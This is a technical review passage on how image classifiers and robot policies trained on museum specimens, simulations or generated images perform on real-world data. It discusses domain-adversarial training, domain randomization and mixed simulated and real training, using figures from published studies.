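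Plants change more when preserved. Drying takes the colour out of the flowers and alters their shape, and many herbarium sheets hold only leaves or fragments. People who photograph living plants usually focus on the flowers, with the leaves small and blurred in the background, so the two kinds of image may show different organs of the same species. When they show the same organ, useful features remain. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2021* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2021) compares a herbarium sheet with a field photograph of the same individual. The colour and reflections differ, but the leaf shape, the veins and the way the leaves join the branch are the same in both.

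Automatic cameras add further difficulties. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (Jain, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) pairs about 2.5 million images from museums and volunteers with pictures from camera traps that attract moths with ultraviolet light. In the trap pictures, insects overlap, move, extend beyond the frame or cover too few pixels to show detail. Entomologists who examined 14,105 of these moths could name the species of only 38 per cent. Many of the other pictures lack the detail needed to identify the species, so no choice of training images would solve the problem.

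A network trained on preserved specimens can still learn the intended feature. Ong, Ab. Hamid and Mahesh (2022), in *Next generation insect taxonomic classification by comparing different deep learning algorithms*, trained networks on photographs of museum insects taken on a rotating plate, then mapped which part of an image most influenced the answer. For the blowfly genus *Chrysomya*, it was the thorax, whose dark, non-metallic surface entomologists also use to tell the genus from a similar one. This is weak evidence, because such a map shows which part of the insect mattered but not which feature of that part. A network could also have scored well on the task of telling insect orders apart by recognizing individual insects, since all 6,272 images came from seven specimens, and Ong and colleagues divided images, not specimens, between training and testing.

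### Butterflies and plants in both directions

Gruner and colleagues used 15 butterfly species, with 150 to 440 images of each, and 11 plant species, with 37 images of each. They trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on images of either the preserved or the living organisms and tested it on both. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over species.

| Trained on | Tested on specimens | Tested on living organisms |
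|---|---|---|
| Butterfly specimens | 100 | 67.52 |
| Wild butterflies | 89.04 | 94.59 |
| Plant specimens | 84.13 | 15.04 |
| Wild plants | 18.88 | 81.23 |

Random guessing would score 6.7 per cent on the butterflies and 9.1 per cent on the plants. The butterfly network trained on specimens scored ten times chance in the wild, so it must have learned much that applies to live butterflies. The plant network hardly beat chance. With a fifth of the photographs held back for testing, its score amounts to about 12 right answers out of 81, where guessing would give about seven.

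The fairest comparison of the two directions uses the same test images. On wild butterflies, a model trained on specimens scored 27 points lower than one trained on wild photographs. On specimens, a model trained on wild photographs scored 11 points lower than one trained on specimens. A likely reason is that the wild photographs include many backgrounds and angles, some close to the museum's view from above, so a rule that works on all of them has a good chance of working on specimens. The specimen photographs hardly vary in background or angle, so many more rules work on them.

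For plants the asymmetry almost disappears, because a model trained on either herbarium sheets or field photographs fails on the other. If the sheets mostly show leaves and the photographs mostly show flowers, neither collection covers what the other shows. The small number of images made the failures worse, but it cannot be the main cause, since about 27 training images per species were enough for more than 80 per cent accuracy on new images of the same kind.

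These figures do not establish that either network learned a wrong target. The plant result looks like weak recognition, since the network had learned from dried leaves and then had to name flowers. The butterfly result could have two causes. Some live butterflies hide the pattern the network needs, and the network may also have relied on something peculiar to the pinned ones. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the 27 points is due to each cause. Recording which species the network confused, sorted by angle and background, would help separate them.

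### Domain-adversarial training

A museum may have thousands of unlabelled field photographs. Domain-adversarial training uses them to discourage a network from relying on features that distinguish specimens from living organisms. Gruner and colleagues' version has three parts: a feature extractor $F$, which turns an image into a list of numbers; a label predictor, which names the species from those numbers; and a discriminator $D$, which predicts from the same numbers whether the image shows a specimen or a living organism.

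Training combines three adjustments. The label predictor names the species of the specimens, and its errors improve both the predictor and the extractor. The discriminator learns to sort specimens from wild photographs. The extractor then changes so as to make the discriminator fail, by reducing the *confusion loss*

$$
L_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_{x \in W} \log\big(1 - D(F(x))\big),
$$

where $W$ is the set of wild photographs and $D(F(x))$ is the probability the discriminator gives to "wild". If the discriminator is 99 per cent sure that a wild photograph is wild, that photograph adds 4.6 to the loss. If it is only 50 per cent sure, the photograph adds 0.69. The extractor can lower the loss only by giving wild photographs features that resemble those of specimens, while the first adjustment keeps the features useful for naming species.

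With this method, accuracy on wild butterflies rose from 67.52 to 79.87 per cent, closing a little under half of the gap to a network trained on wild photographs. Accuracy on wild plants rose from 15.04 to 23.54 per cent, closing about an eighth of the gap. Both gains depended on how the network rescaled its features. Networks commonly do this using averages over each batch of images, so a batch that contains both specimens and wild photographs mixes their averages. The best results came from Transferable Normalization, which keeps the averages separate and gives more weight to features that are similar in both collections. With group normalization, adversarial training did not improve on the original butterfly network.

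The confusion loss doesn't use species labels for the wild photographs. It rewards the extractor for making a wild red admiral resemble a pinned butterfly, even one of another species. The method can therefore discourage the extractor from relying on cues that distinguish specimens from wild photographs, such as a mounting card, without guaranteeing that it learns the intended target instead. This risk is greater when the two collections share few visible features, which may partly explain why the method helped so little with the plants.

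Labelling some of the wild photographs provides information that the loss does not. When Gruner and colleagues added 300 labels for butterflies chosen at random, accuracy rose by about 10 points. They needed about 4,000 random labels to match a network trained only on wild photographs, or about 2,000 when they chose photographs that lay near the boundary between species and differed from one another. Adding 300 labels for the photographs on which the network was most certain raised accuracy by only about one point, because a photograph that the network already classifies confidently and correctly excludes none of the rules it might be using.

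### Herbarium sheets for Amazonian plants

PlantCLEF, an annual competition in plant identification, posed the problem on a much larger scale in 2020 and 2021. For training, the organizers supplied 321,270 herbarium sheets of 997 species, mostly from the Guiana Shield and the northern Amazon, but only 6,316 field photographs. The photographs covered about half the species, and the other 495 appeared only on sheets. The test set contained about five photographs of each of 638 living plants, and the organizers favoured species with few or no field photographs in the training set.

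For each plant, a system had to rank the species from most to least likely. The score was the mean reciprocal rank,

$$
\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_q},
$$

where $Q$ is the number of plants and $\text{rank}_q$ is the position of the right species in the list for plant $q$. A right answer in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1. A random ordering of 997 species would average about 0.0075. The organizers also computed the score separately for difficult species, which people rarely photograph in the field. Most of these had fewer than ten known field photographs in any source the organizers searched.

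The adversarial method used here, unlike Gruner and colleagues', draws on labels from both kinds of image. Its discriminator sorts pairs of images into four groups, according to whether the two show the same species and whether they are the same kind of image. Training succeeds when the discriminator can no longer distinguish pairs that mix a sheet with a photograph from pairs that do not.

*Triplet matching*, by the Malaysian team Neuon AI, does not try to erase the difference between sheets and photographs. One network specializes in each, and a shared final layer turns both kinds of image into points in a common space. Training takes three images at a time: an anchor $a$, an image $p$ of the same species and an image $n$ of another. In its usual form, the loss is

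$$
L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big),
$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the other species is farther away than the matching image by at least $m$. The system then averages a selection of each species' sheets into one reference point, and ranks species by how close their reference points lie to the average of the test plant's photographs. It can in this way name a species that it has never seen alive, provided that what it learned about matching sheets to photographs carries over from other species.

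| Method | All species | Difficult species |
|---|---|---|
| Plain networks, competition images only (2020) | 0.002–0.024 | 0.002–0.011 |
| Plain network, sheets first and then field photographs, with extra data (2020) | 0.112 | 0.013 |
| Triplet matching (2020) | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| Adversarial, several networks combined (2020) | 0.180 | 0.052 |
| Triplet matching, several networks combined (2021) | 0.181 | 0.158 |
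| Adversarial, with taxonomy and plant traits (2021) | 0.198 | 0.093 |

All the scores are low. For comparison, the best system in the 2017 competition, which used well-photographed species, scored 0.92, and the best in 2019 scored 0.36 on tropical plants. Even experts find the tropical flora hard to identify, so the shortage of field photographs explains only part of the drop. Goëau and colleagues expect that the systems would have done considerably worse on these species without the herbarium sheets.

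The plain network and triplet matching, shown in the second and third rows, have almost the same overall score, but triplet matching scored eight times as high on the difficult species. The plain network did well mainly where field photographs existed. Adversarial training had the best overall score in both years, but triplet matching scored highest on the difficult species both times. Part of the adversarial method's gain in 2021 came from extra tasks, such as predicting a plant's genus and family or whether it was a climber, herb, shrub or tree. These tasks let a species with few images benefit from a better-documented relative.

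The network could also have learned a different target from the training set. The organizers' field photographs covered only 502 species, so during training a photograph of a living plant ruled out the other half of the list, the species with only sheets. A network that learned this rule would rank those species lower for every test photograph. The plain network's reciprocal rank of 0.013 on difficult species is what one would expect from such a network, but also from one that didn't know what those species look like alive. Reciprocal rank cannot distinguish these explanations, but counting how often wrong answers fell on species with field photographs could.

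One result from 2021 fits the rival-target explanation poorly. Triplet matching originally represented every species by sheets alone, so no species had the advantage of field photographs. When Neuon AI added field photographs to the reference points of the species that had them, Goëau and colleagues report that results improved for species without field photographs and worsened for species with them. One might have expected the reverse, with test photographs matched more often to the species that had field photographs.

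### From laboratory beetles to beetles in the field

In *BeetleVerse*, Rayeed, East and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier using features from recent pretrained models would work on a beetle collection other than the one it was trained on. They left each model's features unchanged and trained a small classifier on them. The best model, ViLT, had been trained on images paired with text. The classifier scored 0.91 when trained on beetles from London's Natural History Museum and tested on another laboratory collection. It averaged 0.57 when trained on either laboratory collection and tested on a set that includes field photographs.

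The scores of 0.91 and 0.57 are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They correspond to accuracies of 92 and about 59 per cent. Comparing them exaggerates the effect of the move outdoors, because the 0.91 is for naming the genus, while the 0.57 averages two tests on genus with two harder ones on species. On genus alone, the museum-trained classifier's score falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Even these two scores are not directly comparable, since the first test covered 16 genera and the second 57.

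The second test set is also hard in itself. It contains laboratory specimens as well as field photographs, and many of its images are out of focus or show only part of a beetle. When Rayeed and colleagues trained and tested within that set, ViLT identified the genus correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent within the museum collection. Some of the drop in accuracy between the two sets therefore reflects poor images, and the experiment gives no evidence of a particular rival target. Accuracy also depended heavily on the pretrained features. Training on museum specimens and testing on the mixed set gave 69 per cent accuracy on genus with ViLT's features and 19 per cent with those of CLIP, another model trained on images and text.

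### Adding a few field photographs

A few labelled deployment cases can help more than their share of the data suggests. In *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation*, Gardiner, Mougeot and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 101 Danish moth species. Their source examples were curated photographs from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international repository, rather than pinned specimens. The deployment cases came from 12 automatic cameras. Because a resting moth may appear in many frames, the researchers grouped similar pictures before dividing them between training and testing.

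They replaced part of the training set with camera images and compared four models. The first was ConvNeXt-tiny, a small general-purpose network. The second was a copy of it that also learned to reproduce the features of BioCLIP 2, a technique called distillation. The third was BioCLIP 2 itself, a much larger model trained on images of living things, and the fourth was its predecessor, BioCLIP, each with a simple classifier on top. The entries are percentages correct on new camera images.

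| Model | No camera images | 5% camera images | 50% camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 59.4 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with distillation | 64.7 | 79.4 | 89.4 |
| BioCLIP | 71.2 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 91.6 |

Five per cent amounts to about ten camera images per species, and it raised the small networks' accuracy by 13 to 15 points. Gardiner and colleagues had already shrunk half of the curated photographs at random to imitate the cameras' low resolution, so the gain came on top of that. The camera images may have ruled out rules that worked only on curated photographs, or they may have taught the networks to read wing patterns under poor light. The experiment does not separate these effects. (Robotics teams that mix real photographs into simulated ones face the same question.)

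BioCLIP 2 gained only about a point from the same images, a difference that could be chance with 1,010 test images. Gardiner and colleagues therefore recommend that people who can run the large model save scarce expert labels for testing it. When half of its training images came from the cameras, the distilled small network slightly outperformed a BioCLIP 2 trained on none of those images, and it is less than a tenth of the size.

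### Better concepts or familiar images

BioCLIP 2 may do well on images from the Danish cameras because its representation of species doesn't depend on how they were photographed, or because it has already learned from similar pictures. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained it on 214 million images, including 151 million from volunteers, 51.8 million of museum specimens and about 618,000 from camera traps. Most came through GBIF, which also supplied the Danish study's curated photographs. BioCLIP 2's training set therefore already covered most of the difference between source examples and deployment cases, which would be new to a small network.

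Some findings suggest that the model learns better concepts. Gu and colleagues trained it only to match images with the names of organisms, yet its representations of Darwin's finches are ordered roughly by beak size, unlike those of the older CLIP model. In its representations, differences within a species, such as those between males and females or young and adults, lie nearly at right angles to the differences between species, and the angles get closer to 90 degrees as the training set grows. The species therefore remains easy to identify when sex or age varies. If the difference between a pinned and a living moth also lay in such a direction, a classifier trained on one would work on the other. But Gu and colleagues give examples of differences in life stage and sex, not preservation.

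The 97.6 per cent accuracy on curated photographs is weak evidence, because the model may have trained on some of them. Gu and colleagues removed copies and near-copies of their own test images from the training set, but this did not cover the images another team chose later. The 88.3 per cent accuracy on camera images is stronger evidence, because those images came from the second team's own cameras. Still, a model can benefit from training on a million similar pictures even if it never saw the test picture.

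The results so far fit both explanations, and familiarity must account for some of the advantage. Separating the two would require withholding every field photograph of certain species from pretraining, keeping their specimens, and then testing the model on those species in the field. PlantCLEF's difficult species come closest to this design, and the best score on them was 0.158, though with much smaller networks and far less pretraining.

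### When representative examples are no better

A large difference between source examples and deployment cases can cause a proportionately smaller loss of accuracy. In *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues divided 7.3 million volunteer photographs of plants from western North America in several ways, such as by habitat (wild or heavily modified) or by how active the photographer was. For each division, they trained a network on one part and tested it on the other, then compared the loss of accuracy with the difference in species frequencies, measured from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The loss in percentage points was always smaller than the difference in frequencies. For example, when a network trained on photographs from modified habitats was tested on those from wild ones, the frequencies differed by 72 and accuracy fell by 11 points.

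The two numbers are on different scales, so one being smaller means little by itself. A better comparison tests two networks on the same photographs. On frequent species photographed by casual observers, a network trained on casual observers' pictures scored 51.6 per cent, while one trained on active observers' pictures scored 62.5 per cent, even though its training examples were less representative of the test photographs. Sierra and colleagues credit the quality of the active observers' pictures, but the active observers also supplied about three and a half times as many verified images, and Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not isolate causes. All its photographs come from volunteers, so it does not show how well specimens would work as training examples.

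Labelled field data can also make a system worse. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 wildlife cameras over time. Without further training, BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90 per cent accuracy at 161 of them and scored between 50 and 80 per cent at another 162. For each of 20 representative cameras, they retrained the model at regular intervals on everything the camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next interval. Retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent and made the model worse at all 20 cameras.

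Jeon and colleagues identify two causes. First, a camera records whatever walks past. On average, two species make up about 71 per cent of its images and the two rarest have about 49 images between them, but the score counts every species equally. Second, the scenery and the animals change with the seasons, so last month's images are unrepresentative of next month's. Change over time cannot be the whole explanation, because even with training images from the entire period, simple retraining left the model worse than before at 214 of the 546 cameras.

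Of all these results, the camera traps come closest to showing a wrong target. "Name the animal that usually comes here" fits an unbalanced training set well and fails on a balanced test. One of the remedies is aimed at exactly this rule. Let $\eta_c(x)$ be the network's score for species $c$ and $n_c$ the number of training images of that species. *Balanced softmax* trains the network with

$$
L = -\log \frac{n_y e^{\eta_y(x)}}{\sum_c n_c e^{\eta_c(x)}},
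$$

where $y$ is the right species. The formula supplies the frequencies during training, so the network's own scores need not encode them, and in use the researchers drop the $n_c$. They combined this with low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small set of added weights and so preserves more of what pretraining taught. Average accuracy on the 20 cameras rose to 82.2 per cent, above the untouched model's 75.8.

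The recovery does not prove that frequency was the rival target. In a separate comparison, with training images from the whole period, each remedy alone gained less than one point over simple retraining, and only the combination helped substantially. The network may have both favored common species and lost features needed for rare ones. Testing it on common and rare animals against the same backgrounds would help distinguish these two effects.

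The Danish study avoided the problem by design. It used the same number of camera images for every species, kept curated photographs in the mixture, and did not test the classifier on a later season. Its result shows the effect of ten well-chosen field images per species, whereas a newly installed camera records whatever happens to pass. For eight cameras that ran for more than a year, Jeon and colleagues stopped the improved retraining at different points and tested the model on all later images. The model scored 76.2 per cent without retraining, 73.1 per cent when retraining stopped after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8 per cent after half, and 82.7 per cent after three quarters.

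Someone running a camera wants to know in advance whether the model is good enough without retraining and whether the next round of retraining will help. The model's average confidence at a site was only moderately related to its accuracy there. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict from unlabelled images whether an update would improve results, using the model's confidence in one method and image features in another. Both methods did about as well as chance.

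## Rendered images and simulators as examples of the physical world

In a simulator, a program generates every image and movement, so a robotics team that renders mugs can easily vary their colour, lighting and position. A museum photographer has less control, and cannot unfold a butterfly's dried wing or show the same butterfly in flight. If the robotics team knows which attributes to vary, it can add the combinations that its collection lacks. But the program also introduces regularities of its own into the examples, and these are easy to overlook.

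### Appearance and dynamics

Simulated examples differ from the physical world in how things look and how they behave. The *appearance gap* covers textures, lighting, sensor noise and how an object's edges stand out from the background. The *dynamics gap* covers what happens after an action, which depends on friction, contact, weight and the delay between a command and the movement. An image classifier faces only the appearance gap, while a robot that acts on camera images faces both, and its errors can grow because each movement changes what it sees next.

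A learner can exploit regularities that exist only in the simulator, in both perception and control. If rendered objects always have perfectly sharp edges, a detector can learn to respond to the sharpness instead of the object. If simulated motors respond instantly and simulated sensors have no error, a robot can learn fine corrections that a real arm would make too late or in the wrong place. The simulator's test for success can also be wrong, so that training rewards movements that would fail in the real world.

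These faults need different remedies. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on the robot to find differences in dynamics, and comparing sensor readings from matched situations to find differences in appearance. Overshooting or unexpected slipping suggests that the dynamics differ, while a sound plan carried out at the wrong place or time suggests that the sensor readings differ.

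### Domain randomization

When nobody can make the simulator exact, the standard remedy is *domain randomization*. The team chooses which settings to vary, such as the colour of the table or the weight of the mug, and a range for each. The program then draws a random value for every setting before it generates each image or runs each *episode* (one attempt at a task), and the network trains on the resulting mixture.

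For a robot, the result of training is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write the aim as

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\Big[ \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) \Big] \Big],
$$

where $\mu$ is one draw of the settings from their range $\rho_\mu$, $\tau$ is the episode that policy $\pi$ produces under those settings, and $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The policy has to do well on average over all the draws, so a trick that works under only one combination of settings earns little.

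The method works because a feature randomized independently of the label cannot predict it, so using that feature does not improve a network's predictions, however easy it is to extract. But the method does not help with features that the team forgot to vary.

Suppose the team wants to detect whether a mug is on a table. It photographs a table 800 times, choosing bright or dim light and a plain or checked cloth at random, and inserts a rendered mug into 400 of the photographs. The renderer leaves a hard edge around each mug. Half of the real photographs contain a mug. The entries below are the expected percentages of correct answers.

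| Rule for answering "mug" | Training images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 50 | 50 |
| Checked cloth | 50 | 50 |
| A hard edge somewhere | 100 | 50 |
| The shape of a mug | 100 | 100 |

Randomizing the light and cloth has made them useless as cues, but the edge still predicts every label correctly. A detector that relies on the edge never reports a mug in real photographs, because they lack that edge.

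If the team softens the edge in half of the mug images, the edge rule would still be right on 200 mugs and all 400 empty tables, or 75 per cent of the images. To make the edge useless as a cue, the team must also insert other objects, such as bowls, into the 400 images without mugs, with the same mixture of hard and soft edges.

In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) cut household products out of photographs and pasted them into pictures of rooms. Detectors trained on these images focused on the pasted edges. The researchers tried several ways of blending the edges and tested the resulting detectors on real kitchen photographs. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms.

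| Treatment of the pasted edges | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blurring only | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| A mixture of treatments | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different treatments | 73.7 |

Poisson blending smooths the edges and adjusts the lighting, yet using it alone was worse than leaving the edges untouched, perhaps because a single treatment replaces one artefact with another. Repeating a scene with only the blending changed gives the network direct evidence that the edge doesn't matter. Adding distractor objects raised the score further, to 76.2, as the example with the bowls suggests, although distractors also train a detector to tell similar products apart.

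### Early results with rendered images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that rendered training images need not look realistic. They trained networks to report the position of a simple solid, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. For each image, the rendering program drew new colours, gradients or checks for every surface, changed the lights, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten other objects. The networks' estimates were off by about 1.5 cm on average on 480 webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on renders. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Many of the best networks had started from random weights, so they had never trained on a photograph.

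The researchers then removed parts of the randomization. With fewer than 1,000 different textures, accuracy fell sharply. When the training images contained no other objects, the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm on photographs of the object alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on photographs with other objects. In those training images, the rules "find the cone" and "find whatever is on the table" gave the same answer. A network that had learned the second rule would probably make large errors like this, but Tobin and colleagues did not check whether the network's estimates fell on the other objects.

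Results on the VisDA-2017 benchmark were less encouraging. In *VisDA*, Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) rendered 152,397 images from 1,907 three-dimensional models in 12 categories, such as car, horse and knife. They varied the camera angle and light direction but did not give the objects random textures. They then took AlexNet, an early image network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and trained it further.

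| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Renders | New renders | 99.92 |
| Renders | Photographs | 28.12 |
| Photographs | New photographs | 87.26 |

The network trained on renders was right on 64 per cent of the photographs of trains but only 3 per cent of those of people. Random guessing would score about 8 per cent. The network's nearly perfect held-out accuracy did not reveal this problem.

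Entrants in the accompanying competition could also use unlabelled photographs. The winning team trained a larger network on the labelled renders and penalized it when its answers on renders or photographs differed from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This is an alternative to the adversarial training used on the butterflies and plants. On a second set of photographs, the network's accuracy rose from 45.3 to 92.8 per cent, about the same as that of a comparable network trained on labelled photographs from that set. The renders therefore contained enough information to tell the 12 categories apart, unlike the herbarium sheets that showed none of the flowers, although ImageNet pretraining made the task considerably easier.

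### Randomizing friction, delay and noise

Randomizing appearance is meant to teach a network that looks for a cone to ignore the colour of the table. Randomizing dynamics has a different purpose, because a robot that pushes something across the table needs to respond to how slippery the table is. The robot's policy has to work out the current conditions from what has just happened and act accordingly.

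In the experiment by Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, a robot arm pushed a puck to a marked spot. The researchers randomized 95 simulator settings, including the friction and weight of the puck, the damping of the arm's joints, the time between actions and the noise in the sensors. The policy had a memory of recent movements, which it could use to infer how the arm and the puck were responding. Though it trained only in simulation, the policy succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 attempts on the real arm. It did equally well after the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

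A policy trained without randomization failed all ten of its attempts on the real arm, but it also had no memory. The fairer comparison is with a randomized policy without memory, which succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts, so randomization accounted for most of the improvement.

The team also trained policies with memory while holding one setting fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 48 per cent with fixed friction, 29 per cent with a fixed time between actions and 25 per cent without sensor noise. There were too few attempts to rank these three settings, but the last two drops are too large to explain by chance. The policies apparently came to depend on perfectly regular timing or perfectly accurate sensors when trained with them.

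*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a four-legged robot walked with a policy trained without randomized dynamics. Tests in simulation had already shown that the policy could cope with modelling errors larger than the variations used in earlier work. Randomizing a setting is therefore more useful when the policy would otherwise be sensitive to it.

### The cost of randomizing too widely

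A policy that must work on both ice and rubber may move cautiously on an ordinary floor. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three randomization ranges for a walking humanoid, and the narrow range did more harm than the wide one. The error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with a range tuned to the robot, 0.27 with a wider range and 0.35 with a narrower one.

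A wide range of simulator settings can also make the task harder to learn. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a simulated running robot trained with friction values between 0.1 and 0.9 did poorly even under conditions from its own training range. With values between 0.5 and 1.5, randomizing friction produced the most robust policy of those compared. The paper attributes the poor result partly to the difficulty of optimizing over the lower range, and suggests that a policy can do well on the easy conditions and poorly on the rest.

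Varying a feature during training does not guarantee that a network learns to ignore it. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart against backgrounds of random colour. The agent's scores still varied greatly between backgrounds, which suggests that it had learned different behaviour for different colours. Adding a training term that rewarded consistency worked better.

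Randomization can also remove a cue that the network ought to use. Tobin and colleagues' detectors could not learn the colour of a cone, which did no harm because they had to find it by shape. A robot trained in the same way to pick ripe tomatoes would lose its best cue, colour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible combinations of settings can teach a policy to ignore the wrong things, and advises measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. Even well-chosen variation cannot distinguish two goals that coincide in every environment the program generates.

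### Training on simulated and real robot data together

Many robotics teams now add some real examples to the simulated ones. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained policies to copy recorded demonstrations of six tasks, such as moving a cup or closing a cabinet door. They had only 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm and 20 for a humanoid. Training minimized

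$$
L = \alpha L_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{real}},
$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are the average errors on the two kinds of demonstration and $\alpha$ is the share of simulated data in each training batch.

Some of the simulated demonstrations came from "digital cousins", scenes that have the same goal and kinds of object as the real task but copy nothing exactly. These scenes supplied 10,000 demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. Others came from an existing library of simulated kitchen tasks.

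| Training data | Average success on real robots (%) |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3 |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1 |
| Real and existing library | 76.8 |
| All three | 83.2 |

One task, closing the cabinet door, inflates the difference. The arm succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts when trained on real demonstrations alone, and in every attempt when trained on any of the mixtures. Without that task, the average success rate still rises from 52 to 80 per cent.

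In a more direct test of how the simulated data helped, Maddukuri and colleagues removed every real demonstration in which the object stood in the middle of the work area, but left such cases in the simulated data. Adding the digital cousins raised success on real objects placed in the middle from 43 to 100 per cent for the humanoid, but only from 11 to 28 per cent for the arm. Simulated examples can thus fill gaps in the real ones, though not reliably.

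The mixture of real and simulated data needed careful tuning. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, the humanoid succeeded most often, 95 per cent of the time, when 99 per cent of the training samples were simulated. When the simulated share was 99.5 per cent or more, success fell to as low as 60 per cent, so the few real examples were still essential. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for giving real data extra weight. In the cup task, however, the best mixture gave real data less weight, since training drew each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one, if the demonstrations were of similar length. Developers probably have to find the best ratio for each task by trial.

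Success also fell when the simulated camera did not roughly match the real one, from 95 to 70 per cent on the humanoid's cup task and from 67 to 56 per cent on one of the arm's tasks. Most of the tasks involved picking up and placing objects. Maddukuri and colleagues left high-precision insertion for later work and noted that cloth and liquids remain hard to simulate.

In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid without any demonstrations on the real robot. They photographed the real room with a smartphone, reconstructed it in a simulator and had people control a simulated robot to record 15 demonstrations of each of three tasks. A program generated hundreds more from these by moving the objects and the robot's starting point. Each trained policy then attempted each task 20 times on the real robot.

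| Demonstrations per task | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 real | 46.7 |
| 100 simulated | 43.3 |
| 800 simulated | 66.7 |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 53.3 |

The best policy still failed in a third of attempts. The simulation also contained a good deal of information about the real setup, because the backgrounds came from photographs of the room and the researchers had calibrated the simulated camera against the robot's. Realistic appearance helped most with objects. In a test on one task with 100 simulated demonstrations, the robot picked up a banana in 10 of 20 attempts after training on reconstructions from the photographs, and in 3 of 20 after training on ordinary rendered surfaces.

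Adding 100 real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones made the policy worse, and a smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They collected 25 real demonstrations with a banana in the lower part of a table and 25 simulated ones with it in the upper part. They made another training set by replaying the simulated movements on the real robot and replacing the simulated images with real ones, keeping the action labels the same. The entries in the results table are successes on the real robot.

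| Training set | Banana in upper part | Banana in lower part |
|---|---|---|
| Real, lower part | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Simulated, upper part | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Both, with real images throughout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In the plain mixture, every simulated image shows the banana in the upper part and every real image shows it in the lower part. Whether an image looks simulated or real therefore predicts where to reach as well as the banana does, just as card colour predicted species in the museum. On the real robot every image looks real, so a robot that had learned to go by the look of the image would reach for the lower part. That fits the drop from four successes to two in the upper part, and the recovery once all the images were real. With five attempts per entry, the drop alone could be chance. Yang and colleagues attribute it more generally to the visual mismatch.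 A record of where the failed reaches went would show whether the robot had learned this rule.

Mixing simulated and real data can help. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), raising the amount of simulated data from one to five times the amount of real data increased one policy's success rate on real robots from 0.6 to 0.8 on one task and from 0.3 to 0.5 on another. Both tasks required close control of contact, and a different kind of policy never succeeded at either one with any mixture.

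### Images from generative models

A generative model can produce a picture of a mug from the word "mug", without a three-dimensional model or renderer. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found that more realistic pictures made worse training examples. They used 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet categories, giving each generator only the category's name. They then trained a standard classifier on each set.

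| Source of training images | New images from the same source (%) | Real photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6 | 45.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 92.6 | 39.4 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9 | 9.9 |

For these generators, classifiers with higher accuracy on held-out generated images had lower accuracy on photographs. The relation was weaker across all 13, but classifiers trained on the four sets with the highest held-out accuracy all had at most 22 per cent accuracy on photographs.

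The newer generators tend to place one object in the centre against a plain or blurred background. Each picture may look convincing, and a classifier trained on photographs usually recognizes it, but together the pictures cover little of the variety of real scenes. Fine texture is also a problem. Classifiers given only estimated depth, which keeps an object's shape and removes its texture, lost much less accuracy on real images than classifiers given only patches nine pixels wide.

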